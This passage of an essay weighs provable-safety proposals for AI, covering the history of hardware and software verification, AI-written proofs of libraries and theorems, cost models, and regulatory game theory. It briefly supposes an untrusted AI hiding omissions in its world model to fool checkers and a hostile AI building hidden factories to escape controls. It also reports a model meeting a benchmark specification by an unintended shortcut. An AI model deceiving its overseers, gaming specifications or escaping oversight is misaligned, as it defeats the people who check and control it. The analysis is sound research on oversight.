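Cohn had already warned against calling the chip verified in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*. A proof can apply only to a description of a chip or of its designer's intention. When she first formalised the block diagram, she accidentally swapped two line names. The flawed version still gave plausible results, and she later noticed the error by chance. Her proofs also left out resets and memory time-outs, which matter for safety. She wanted anyone using the word "verified" to state which levels the proof connects, which behaviour it omits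 and what it assumes.

Promotional material from RSRE and Charter Technologies, a company that sold VIPER development tools, was less careful. It described a chip with "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. In 1991 Charter sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the ministry had misrepresented the proof. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who later wrote a history of the field, *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), had predicted with two colleagues that a court would one day have to decide what counts as a proof. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial.

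### Reliability without proof

By 1996 Hoare had changed his mind about the danger of incorrect programs. The problem of program correctness had turned out to be "far less serious than predicted", he wrote in a passage quoted on Regehr's blog. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he credited software's reliability to design reviews, targeted tests and the steady removal of errors from products already in use. Formal methods had played only a small direct part, although Hoare thought they had given programmers useful concepts.

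According to AcaWiki's summary of Hoare's *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, professional software had between 1 and 10 errors per 1,000 lines, so a system of ten million lines would have 10,000 to 100,000 errors. Yet software errors accounted for only about ten of several thousand deaths connected with computers.

Hoare's evidence counts strongly against the old predictions of disaster and gives reason to doubt that unproved systems must fail. But the errors left in software were mostly harmless because ordinary use seldom triggered them, and an attacker can look for them. Fixing errors in products already in use also works only if people survive the failures and can still change the product. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neither condition to hold for superhuman AI. The evidence therefore counts more against their view of ordinary software than against their fears about AI.

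Evidence that proof prevents faults arrived in 2011. John Regehr and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a program they wrote to generate random C programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose middle part has a machine-checked proof. Csmith found bugs in every compiler, but none in the verified part of CompCert. After about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler that Csmith had not caught producing wrong code. The clearest account among the controversy's own documents is a reader's comment on *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019), a retrospective by one of the 1979 authors.

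The faults that Csmith did find in CompCert were in parts without a proof, such as the code that reads the source text. The crash in the verified compression library also came from unproved code. These results largely meet the 1979 demand for objective evidence, at least for a compiler, which has an unusually clear job. But random tests cannot show that the specification is right, and they do not look for weaknesses as an intelligent attacker would.

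### Whether the 1979 paper set computing back

In his reply to Hatfield-Dodds, Omohundro wrote that the paper by De Millo and colleagues "set back computer science by decades" and that the world had suffered "disastrous consequences" since. Elsewhere he blamed a long tradition of sloppy programming for failures such as the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which caused over $10 billion in damage.

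The paper influenced some readers. Allan Pomerantz, a business computing manager, wrote in 1979 that it had explained why he should not look for formal proofs of his programs. Lamport also called it influential. It may well have discouraged students and funders, but we can't know what would have happened without it.

But most of the evidence points to other causes. In 1979, twelve years after Floyd's paper, De Millo and colleagues could already say that nobody had verified a working system. Work also continued after their paper. Barwise reported in 1989 that people were spending millions of dollars a year on verification, and VIPER, HOL and the FM8502 all date from the decade after 1979. The technical obstacles were severe. Maurer, a supporter of verification, estimated in 1979 that proving a two-page program for writing cheques would cost about $10,000, and admitted that this was not worth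 the money. VIPER stalled partly because nobody had yet proved basic facts about strings of bits. According to van Emden, projects that began in the late 1960s had still not affected how people built software more than twenty years later.

According to Hoare, another reason was that customers found software reliable enough without proofs. A more favourable paper in 1979 would not have changed that or made proofs easier to produce. Omohundro's charge that the 1979 paper delayed the field by decades is therefore very hard to believe, though the paper may have delayed parts of the field by some years. It ended with a request that colleagues not confine research to verification, even if the verifiers turned out to be right.

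### The old objections today

Machine checking and AI have answered the objections about labour much better than those about meaning:

| Objection | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobody will read the proofs | A small checker reads them |
| Automatic verification is out of the question | AI has verified a compression library with little human help |
| No system that does real work can be verified | CompCert and the seL4 kernel are counterexamples |
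| Every change needs a new proof | Proofs of unchanged parts often carry over, as Maurer replied |
| Somebody must verify the verifier | The problem is smaller, but one file could fool two Lean checkers in July 2026 |
| The step from wishes to specification is informal | Unchanged |
| The label "verified" breeds overconfidence | Unchanged |
| No proof covers a physical machine | Unchanged, though monitors and cautious models can reduce the danger |

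Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), a summary of a recent review of the 1979 paper, also finds that AI has weakened the technical objections and that writing specifications remains hard. It dismisses the worry about overconfidence, arguing that this worry assumes the worst about tools and engineers. But VIPER's advertisements claimed more than anyone had proved, even though its engineers were careful.

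Mathematicians have begun to use machine checkers where the social process failed. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, reviewers said they were only 99% sure of the proof, so he produced a formal one. Lipton mentions this case but still thinks a good proof has to explain why something is true, and he asks, "Who proves that the specification is correct?"

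People who read and reuse a proof look for bad reasoning, but they also notice when a theorem has an odd assumption or does not say what its author intended. A checker finds bad reasoning far better than people do, but it does not detect these other problems. A person had to notice Cohn's interchanged lines, for example, because the formal reasoning from the flawed description was valid. If AI writes long proofs that nobody reads, their users will need another way to find such mistakes, such as testing the specification on examples or having critics attack it.

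Both sides can claim this history as a precedent. It supports advocates of provable safety in cases where engineers have designed the whole system, because CompCert did what De Millo and colleagues thought impossible. A DNA synthesiser that makes only approved sequences is partly such a system, although attackers can tamper with the machine. An AI that advises the public raises the harder problem Barwise described, because its effects depend on what its users believe and want, which the CompCert and VIPER proofs did not have to model.

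## Whether AI can make proofs and models cheap in time

The CompCert compiler and the seL4 kernel show that experts can verify useful software, but the work was very slow. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is fewer than two lines of verified code per person per working day. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

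Omohundro's plan to verify the world's infrastructure is affordable only if AI does most of the work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make proofs much cheaper and to write so much code that people would rather see a proof than review the code themselves.

### Two forecasts from 2024

Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote in their 2024 project list, *Provably Safe AI*, that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years. They thought an AI tool might then turn a specification into a verified program in an afternoon. In their hopeful scenario, someone would adapt Meta's Llama 4 model for this purpose in 2025, people would give it their existing code and documents, and the world's software vulnerabilities would quickly disappear.

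Dickson's fourth limit was that AI would not help much with modelling until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. This prediction and the two-year forecast could both be right, because Dickson meant models of things like cells and human bodies, while the forecast was about theorems.

### Writing verified programs

In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues tested AI on "vericoding", in which a person supplies a formal specification and the AI writes both the program and the proof. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference is probably because Dafny and Verus, the verifier used for Rust, leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean users have to write out more of it. AI's success rate on the easier task of proving that an existing program meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

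The benchmark has more than 12,000 problems. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, tried newer models on 423 of the Lean problems. Some concern arithmetic on very large numbers, stored as strings of zeros and ones. In simplified notation, the specification for addition is

```
value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b)
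```

The AI has to write `add` and prove that this equation holds for all strings a and b. Yao's harness rejected any answer that used known tricks, such as adding a new axiom or leaving a gap in the proof.

| Model and method | Model calls per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original 2025 test | Up to 5 or 10 | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4, nearly the same method | Up to 5 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, memory of failed attempts and a library search tool | Up to 10 | 60.3% |
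| The same, with a larger budget | Up to 50 | 95.0% |

The newer model barely outperformed the old one under the old conditions. Nearly all of the improvement came from letting it think before answering, learn from its own errors, look up existing theorems and keep trying. These methods were also cheap. Yao estimates that the ten-call run cost about $65 for all 423 problems, or roughly 25 cents per solved problem, assuming ideal discounts for repeated text.

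But the test started from specifications that others had prepared. Yao left out the other Lean problems because AI had translated their specifications from ordinary language or informal code, or because the specifications came partly from material collected on GitHub. The 95% figure therefore applies to problems chosen for their better specifications.

Even these can allow an unintended answer. In one attempt that Yao prints, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed to convert both strings to ordinary numbers, add them and convert the sum back. That satisfies the equation above, but it uses Lean's built-in addition, so the AI never writes the algorithm the problem is about.

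### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Benchmark problems are also much smaller than the software people rely on. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Programmers had already written small test programs that feed each input to part of a library.

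Claude proved a theorem about 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026):

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled test program exits normally, with no crash,
    memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. AI has made proofs easier to produce, but they are still long. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

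The project covers far more software than seL4 did, but it proves much less about each program. For example, a library that turned every photograph upside down could still satisfy the no-crash theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover library code that the test program never calls, and it assumes that a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor is correct.

Most desktop computers and servers do not use RISC-V processors. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) writes that the more widely used x86 design is notably harder to model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's team published a proof covering everything a Linux process does while it runs one complete x86 program. They believe it is the first of its kind.

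Nobody had to write 123 separate specifications, because software converted the existing fuzz tests into formal statements and "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format. This is a stronger result than showing that the code does not crash, but the proof also relied on a specification that people had agreed on decades earlier.

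### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

AI has also formalised two of the hardest proofs in mathematics, which means rewriting them so that a computer can check every step. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began formalising its proof in Lean in 2024, and people expected the project to take years. In September 2026 Claude completed a formalisation in 11 days, as described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

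Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, producing about six billion tokens of output. They used a general-purpose model with no special training for the task. One researcher gave occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish first. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that tracks which theorems depend on which.

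The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. In November 2024 a participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) wrote that getting people to formalise the proof was "hopeless" and suggested the task as a standard challenge for AI. The AI company Axiom Math completed the formalisation in October 2026, according to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

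One part of the classification, the odd order theorem, allows a direct comparison with human work. People had formalised it years before, and a Chinese team did so again in 2026 with AI agents, as Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reported:

| Project | People | Time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem, without AI | 15 | 6 years | |
| Odd order theorem and three later results, with AI | 6 named researchers | 7 months | 994,000 |
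| Fermat's Last Theorem, with AI | 1 researcher giving occasional instructions | 11 days | 13 million |
| Whole classification, with AI | 31 named contributors, 4 of them core | 24 days | 43.1 million |

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 names. If all 31 people had worked on it every day for 24 days, they would have put in two or three person-years, not counting earlier preparation. They gave the AI agents an initial blueprint of the proof, so the agents did not have to plan everything themselves. Progress was still faster than specialists expected. In early September, a member of the Chinese team said that a full formalisation of the classification was still a very long way off, and Axiom published one less than eight weeks later.

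These results show that AI can write enormous proofs. They are weaker evidence that it can write specifications, because mathematicians had already agreed on what the theorems say. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that Claude had proved the same statement of Fermat's theorem that was already in Lean's main library, but no such reference statement exists for the safety of a power grid.

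The work did improve the informal mathematics. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed a correction or a different argument. One concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the team had to use a different argument. Formalising a safety argument might expose hidden assumptions in the same way, but only if someone had written them into the argument, since a checker can't find a faulty statement about rain, for example, in a model that never mentions it.

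### How much AI has helped with models and specifications

There is little direct evidence, and most of it concerns computers. Leip's team needed a formal model of an x86 processor and its surroundings, and built its framework with AI and "expert human guidance". AI has therefore helped with a complicated model, but engineers designed the processor and its maker publishes a manual, whereas biologists have no manual for a cell. Anyone can also test the processor model by running the same instructions on a real chip.

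Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had an AI write a formal model of a software package, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run shows the software is correct, because nobody has established that the model and the specification are right. They write that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but Cherny's example supports them, because a model only has to be right about a bug to find it, while a proof of safety needs a model that is right about everything relevant.

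In *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate ordinary-language requirements for nine Lockheed Martin control systems into formal specifications that an automatic verifier could check. This could save engineers a tedious step, and newer models translate precise statements much more accurately than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But the engineers had already decided what the systems should do.

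Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, kept the most detailed record of the work that AI still leaves to people. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes five weeks in which he directed a small team of AI agents. They produced a large body of formal mathematics, a verified compiler and a processor design that he submitted for manufacture. He read none of the proofs. In the first submission, only 288 of the chip's 902 one-bit memory elements came from descriptions that Lean had checked, and weaker automatic tools checked other links in the design.

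Hickey spent his time deciding what he wanted and reading what the agents had proved. Over a measured period of almost five days, he worked about 37 hours, including short breaks, or between seven and eight hours a day. He did not publish a breakdown of that time. His involvement grew over the five weeks even as the agents became more independent, because he moved from running them to deciding on statements and designs. He got far more done with the agents handling the proofs, but his own workload did not fall much.

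None of these projects measured how much AI speeds up modelling or writing specifications. Nobody seems to have shown that AI can produce a sound over-approximation of electrical grids, epidemics or human biology. ARIA has cancelled the machine-learning work in its programme.

The two-year forecast about theorem proving was accurate, although general-purpose models, rather than an adapted Llama 4, reached the predicted level in 2026. AI can now produce small verified programs in less than an afternoon. The rest of the hopeful scenario has not happened, as the hundreds of bugs in heavily tested libraries show. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) thinks AI has made verification mainstream, but is not much reassured to hear that a system has been verified, because verified systems can still have bugs.

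Dickson's limit was too pessimistic if it covers models of software and processors, because AI already helps with those without being superintelligent. No serious test has confirmed or refuted the limit for the physical and biological models that Dickson mainly had in mind.

### How far cheap proofs lower the total cost

Suppose proof takes 80% of the labour in a verification project, and modelling and specifying take the other 20%. These figures are illustrative, since the real shares vary and nobody has measured a typical one. If proof becomes 100 times cheaper and nothing else changes, then

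```
new cost = 0.20 + 0.80 / 100 = 0.208 of the old cost
saving   = 1 / 0.208         = about 4.8 times cheaper
```

A project that used to take 20 person-years would still take about four. Even if proof became free, the cost could not fall below the 20% spent on everything else, so the project would never become more than five times cheaper. The result depends heavily on the starting share:

| Share of labour spent on proof (illustrative) | Total saving if proof is 100 times cheaper | Saving if proof is free |
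|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

The first row might describe a compression library with a published standard. The last row might describe a biology laboratory, where making proofs easier to produce would hardly matter because almost all of the work would go into finding out how the world behaves and what people want.

If proof accounts for 80% of a project's cost, making it 1,000 times cheaper instead of 100 times cheaper reduces the total cost by a factor of 4.98 instead of 4.8. But if proof became 100 times cheaper and modelling and specifying became ten times cheaper, the project would cost 0.02 + 0.008 = 0.028 of the original amount, a reduction by a factor of about 36.

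Measurements of the resources that proof requires are unreliable too. Hickey's project measured the resources used for verification relative to other work and circulated the result internally, then withdrew it the same day. The ratio had varied by a factor of 52 across three runs.

The calculation treats each project as separate, so it is too pessimistic for some kinds of software. Claude's 239 entry points all used the same model of a RISC-V processor and the same definition of a crash, so each accounted for only a tiny part of the work of writing them. Omohundro's plan to verify the world's infrastructure benefits in the same way wherever many systems share the same parts. Sharing helps less with city water supplies and hospitals, which vary more from one to the next.

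Faster proofs can also make specification easier. When a proof took years, a team that found a mistake in its requirements might have to redo much of the work. Now it can try a specification, see what follows from it, and change it the next day. Nobody has measured this benefit, but it may be large for requirements that people can judge quickly. It would be small for a model of an epidemic, because finding a mistake in the model can require data from another epidemic.

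Based on their forecast, Goldhaber and Omohundro sensibly recommended preparing for future AI tools instead of putting large efforts into building systems with the tools of 2024. Their list started with better methods for writing specifications and included a formal description of mechanical engineering. If proofs keep getting easier to produce without much help from safety researchers, these are the tasks that most need the researchers' time.

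### Whether the help arrives before the danger

Advocates reasonably argue that AI might become superhuman at writing proofs while it is still too limited to threaten anyone. Writing a proof is a narrower skill than running a company or designing a virus, and AI can practise it endlessly because a proof checker can mark every attempt. People could use the time before more dangerous AI arrives to secure the systems it might attack.

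In cybersecurity there was no such interval. Proving that a program has no memory errors takes skills close to those needed to find and exploit one. In May 2026, five months before Anthropic announced its library proofs, Yao said Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Anthropic had held the model back from public release. When Anthropic announced the proofs, it began with the same problem, that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software.

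Defenders still have one lasting advantage, because a proof rules out every bug of a certain kind in a given version of a program, while an attacker can use a bug only until someone repairs it. But defenders' work is slower, since they have to install the verified version wherever people use the old one. Omohundro expects a dangerous transition in which attackers target older systems not designed for verification, and thinks it may involve great hardship and loss of life.

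Models of the physical world are harder to produce in time, partly because some evidence takes time to collect however capable the AI is. The operator of the open water tank, for example, wanted to show that the chance of a severe downpour was at most one in 10,000 per hour. By the formula for clean test records, 95% confidence would require about 30,000 hours without such a downpour, or nearly three and a half years, even if each hour were independent. An AI could find old records or use a theory of the local climate, but it could not speed up the collection of new weather data.

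Users would also have reason to distrust an AI capable of building a good model of human biology, because it would know a great deal about how to harm people. They could still accept its proofs if a sound checker verified them, but no comparable program could check whether its model was right.

For example, an untrusted AI could deliberately leave rain out of its model of the tank. Its proofs would still be valid, so a better checker would not help. Someone would have to notice the omission, either by knowing about rain already or by comparing the model with independent records.

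People can make some of the other help checkable. As the seL4 team had done, Hickey's agents proved that each long specification implied a shorter statement in simpler words. For the tank, a specification hundreds of lines long might come with the single claim that the modelled level never exceeds 100. An operator who read only that claim could miss other requirements in the specification, but could not be misled into thinking it required more than it did. The proof protects the reader from a confusing specification, but it does not show that the modelled level matches the actual water level in the tank.

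The available checks on models are experiments, data the AI had no chance to influence, and attempts by people or other AIs to find omissions. In Hickey's project, the checker and the agents' reviews of one another caught more than 250 design errors, so this kind of criticism can find many mistakes. But his agents were all versions of Claude, which might share the same blind spots, and they had no reason to hide mistakes from each other, whereas an adversarial AI might have one.

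This favours using AI first on systems that people can already model fairly well. Engineers can test an AI's model of a processor against the real chip in seconds and compare a model of a water network with years of measurements. An AI's model of how a new protein affects the human body would take much longer to check, even if proofs became faster, and some of the necessary experiments would be unethical.

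## Competitive costs and the need for coordination

Using AI only where people can model its surroundings would leave a lot of profitable work undone. A developer that ignored the restriction could do that work, and many customers would never ask for a safety proof. Some critics therefore expect developers that offer safety guarantees to lose business to competitors that don't, even if researchers solve the technical problems.

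### Where the costs fall

Suppose a delivery company has 1,000 tasks a day that an AI could do, from planning routes to answering complaints, and every action has to pass a gatekeeper. The figures are invented:

| | Tasks lost | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the AI could do | | 1,000 |
| Nobody can write a usable specification, as with letters to customers | 400 | 600 |
| Building the model and specification would cost more than the task earns | 150 | 450 |
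| The gatekeeper refuses a harmless action | 45 | 405 |
| The certificate arrives too late | 15 | 390 |

The company gets 39% of the work done, while a competitor without a gatekeeper can do all of it. Faster provers would recover the 15 tasks lost to delay, and a more exact model would recover some of the 45 refused tasks. Easier modelling would add some of the 150 tasks that were not worth the trouble. None of these improvements would help with the 400 tasks that have no specification.

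Delays can be much longer than in this example. A logical check on a bank transfer takes less than a millisecond, but a biosafety board might take weeks to approve a new DNA sequence. On the other hand, a company with a gatekeeper can replace its AI with a newer one without a new proof, because the proof was never about the AI. The company needs new modelling only when the surroundings or the rules change.

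Few measurements of these costs exist. The customer-service study by Sah and colleagues provides little evidence about the refusals a sound checker would cause, because its verifier had no proofs to check.

### How much work proof could cover

In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, the 2024 project list, Omohundro wrote that an AI that cannot prove its actions safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". A commenter replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use seemed "near certain to be cripplingly uncompetitive", even with a massive effort to improve verification. Hatfield-Dodds made a similar argument about replacing general AI with verified software. He would gladly use such software wherever it works better, but he doubts that it will beat machine learning at what machine learning does best, so the remaining uses would still need to be made safe.

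Whether the commenter is right depends largely on which uses count as dangerous. DNA synthesis and the control of power grids are a small part of the economy, and a rule that covered only them would not affect most AI companies. If AI that can manipulate people also counts as dangerous, the rule would cover nearly every product that writes to customers, and the commenter is probably right.

Another critic asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work advanced AI could do if her approach limited it to tasks with formally checkable answers. In her essay, she had said only that suitable fields are more common than people might think. She also argued that many narrow applications could add up to a fairly general capability, because people could reuse the same process to build each one.

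The labour this requires looks manageable. If each narrow gatekeeper took two person-years to build, a company with 2,000 engineers could build 1,000 of them in a year. But together they would cover only the work that somebody can specify. The delivery company could have excellent gatekeepers for its routes, warehouses and payments, and still lose customers to a competitor whose AI also does work that nobody can specify, such as answering the telephone.

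The burden of provable safety also depends on how much the world model has to cover. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic argued that the model would need nearly as much intelligence as the AI it helps to check. If the AI writes software, for example, the model must distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown flaw. Otherwise the gatekeeper has to reject all code.

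An advocate replied that modest specifications need much less detail. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and a proof that an AI never copies itself to an outside computer might not need an elaborate model either. The critic answered that ordinary engineering tools can already check such things, so a world model is worth building only if it allows checks that those tools can't do. The critic doubted that a model much less capable than the AI would allow such checks. The advocate suggested, as an example, a model of the human body that could show whether a drug is harmful to swallow. Nobody has such a model, so the example doesn't show how many useful checks are beyond current engineering tools but don't require a very intelligent model.

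Dickson made a different economic argument, that guarantees about physical systems would be worth so much money that several well-known examples would already exist if they were remotely practical. The lack of examples is decent evidence about drones and DNA synthesisers, but weaker evidence about software, where AI has since made proofs far cheaper. The argument also implies that some customers will pay for a guarantee where one is practical, so a gatekeeper need not always be a handicap. For example, a grid operator liable for blackouts might well choose the supplier with the proof.

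### A game between two developers

Where customers do not pay for safety, developers can end up in a trap. Suppose two of them, A and B, each decide whether to use gatekeepers. If both do, each earns 70. If only one does, its competitor takes many of its customers, so the careful developer earns 40 and the other earns 100. If neither does, they compete on equal terms again, but accidents and public distrust hurt both, and each earns 60. In each cell, A's earnings come first:

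| | B uses a gatekeeper | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses a gatekeeper** | 70, 70 | 40, 100 |
| **A does not** | 100, 40 | 60, 60 |

If B uses a gatekeeper, A earns 70 with one and 100 without. If B doesn't use one, A earns 40 with a gatekeeper and 60 without. A therefore does better without one whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop their gatekeepers and earn 60 each, although they could have earned 70 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

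Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 35 on any developer without a gatekeeper:

| | B uses a gatekeeper | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses a gatekeeper** | 70, 70 | 40, 65 |
| **A does not** | 65, 40 | 25, 25 |

A now does better with a gatekeeper whether or not B uses one, since 70 is more than 65 and 40 is more than 25. The same is true for B, so both use gatekeepers, earn 70 each and pay no penalty.

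The size of the penalty matters. Dropping the gatekeeper gains 30 when the competitor keeps its own, so a penalty of 25 would still leave a profit of 5 for whoever dropped it alone. The penalty also has to be likely. If the regulator catches an offender with probability q and imposes a penalty P, the developers keep their gatekeepers only if

```
q × P > 30
```

A regulator that catches half of all offenders needs a penalty above 60. With a penalty of 35, it has to catch at least six in seven.

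Two developers who compete year after year might keep their gatekeepers without a regulator. Suppose each threatens to abandon gatekeepers for good if the other ever does. A developer that drops its gatekeeper then gains 30 in the first year but loses 10 in every later year, so it loses overall if it values next year's earnings at more than 75% of this year's. However, a developer that expects to win the race within two years has little to fear from the threat. The threat also requires each developer to be able to see what the other is doing.

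The game also assumes that accidents harm the developers enough that both want a rule. If most of the harm fell on other people, each developer might earn 80 when neither used a gatekeeper, and they would have no reason to ask for regulation. Once both had dropped their gatekeepers, a penalty of 35 would not lead either to restore its gatekeeper, because it would still earn 45 after the penalty but only 40 as the sole developer using one.

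### Who would have to comply

A rule requiring provable safety would have to reach every company and government able to build or run dangerous AI, and everyone who holds a capable open-weight model. This makes it harder for a regulator to know whom to watch than if there were only two developers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, alter and run it without anyone's approval, and regulators cannot later recall the copies.

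In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro argue against two other policies. They say that a pause in AI development would be unstable because China or another country could speed up while the United States waited, and that limits on open-weight models would fail because any group can release weights through a file-sharing network. Both arguments apply equally to a rule that every AI must have a gatekeeper. A commenter objected that even an unstable pause would help by providing more time. This is also a fair defence of a gatekeeper rule that doesn't cover every AI, provided that a single system outside the rule could not cause a catastrophe.

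Advocates have two answers. One is to harden the targets, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, so that a power station, say, accepts only commands that pass its own gatekeeper. The owners of the targets then have to comply, rather than the AI developers. A power station's owner would suffer from an attack and so has a reason to pay for protection, whatever other owners do. A company that makes DNA synthesisers has less reason, because the victims of a virus would mostly be other people, and a strict machine could lose sales to a permissive one. This puts synthesiser makers in much the same position as the two AI developers.

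One commenter expected hardening to require something like a Manhattan Project lasting five to ten years, even with powerful AI assistance, because people would have to replace physical equipment and change how they work. Omohundro expects AI to do most of the work but suspects that the big changes will not begin until AI has caused disasters.

An AI might also avoid the protected infrastructure. Another commenter imagined a hostile AI building its own hidden factories. Omohundro agreed that this problem could be huge and said that his designs for a safe future require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. So hardening reduces the need for universal compliance for a while, but his long-term plan still depends on everyone complying.

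The other answer is to constrain the hardware. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and few companies make them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), based on an idea of Dalrymple's, proposes enclosing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip's use. That processor could report on this use or enforce rules, such as a limit on the total computing power used to train one model. If someone tried to break in, the device could permanently disable the chip, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

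At first, a handful of chipmakers would then have to comply, rather than everyone with a copy of a model. The plan would not cover ordinary chips that people already own, and it would fail against models small enough to run on a phone. It would work best if the most dangerous systems continued to need large data centres, where a regulator could also find them most easily.

### Certificates between rivals

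Ammann argues that formal guarantees would make agreements easier to reach. Suppose two rival states would both accept a limit on the computing power they use for training, but neither wants the other's inspectors in its data centres. If they can write the limit as a formal statement, each can send the other a certificate of compliance, which the recipient can verify with its own checker.

The check does not depend on the honesty of the sender or the trustworthiness of the AI that found the proof. A report that a model passed its safety tests, however, convinces only those who trust the testers or can examine the model and the tests themselves, and the developer may want to keep both secret. In the game, better certificates would raise q, so a moderate penalty could be enough.

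This is a strong argument for formal guarantees, even if they do not cover everything that matters. A treaty can be useful if it covers one clearly defined quantity, but the certificate has to describe accurately what the other side is doing.

### Whether the machine matches the proof

Dickson's fifth limit is that people cannot transport a proof about a physical machine and check it elsewhere as they would a mathematical proof. If a DNA synthesiser arrives with a valid proof that a machine of its design makes only approved sequences, the buyer might still have to take it apart to check that every wire matches the design and that nobody has added a back door. A chatbot user sees only text from a distant computer and cannot tell from the text which program produced it. Dickson concludes that guarantees about deployed systems would need intensive, continuous physical inspection, which AI companies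 would probably refuse and which would create security risks.

Ammann's answer is to combine the certificate with cryptographic evidence about the system. One such method is remote attestation, which *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes as signing a measurement of a system with a key that the system keeps in protected memory. For a chatbot, it could work like this:

1. The chipmaker puts a secret key inside each chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check its signatures.
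2. When the chip loads a program, it computes a short fingerprint of the code. Changing even one character of the code would change the fingerprint.
3. The user sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint together with that number, which shows that the answer is new and not a recording.
5. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the safety certificate.

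*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that users could learn in this way whether they are dealing with the system that evaluators examined. Their software could warn them of a mismatch, as a browser warns about a website without a valid security certificate.

Attestation is an established technique, and it largely answers Dickson's objection about software on a distant computer, as long as the chip can be trusted. It does not help if someone altered the chip during manufacture, and anyone who extracts the secret key can sign whatever they like. In 2018 researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow. Attestation also covers only the chip, so a synthesiser's processor could run exactly the right program while a second, hidden controller operated the pumps.

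The other method, a zero-knowledge proof, lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball, and her colour-blind friend Ben thinks they are identical. Ben holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and secretly decides whether to swap them. He shows her the balls again, and Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 right answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

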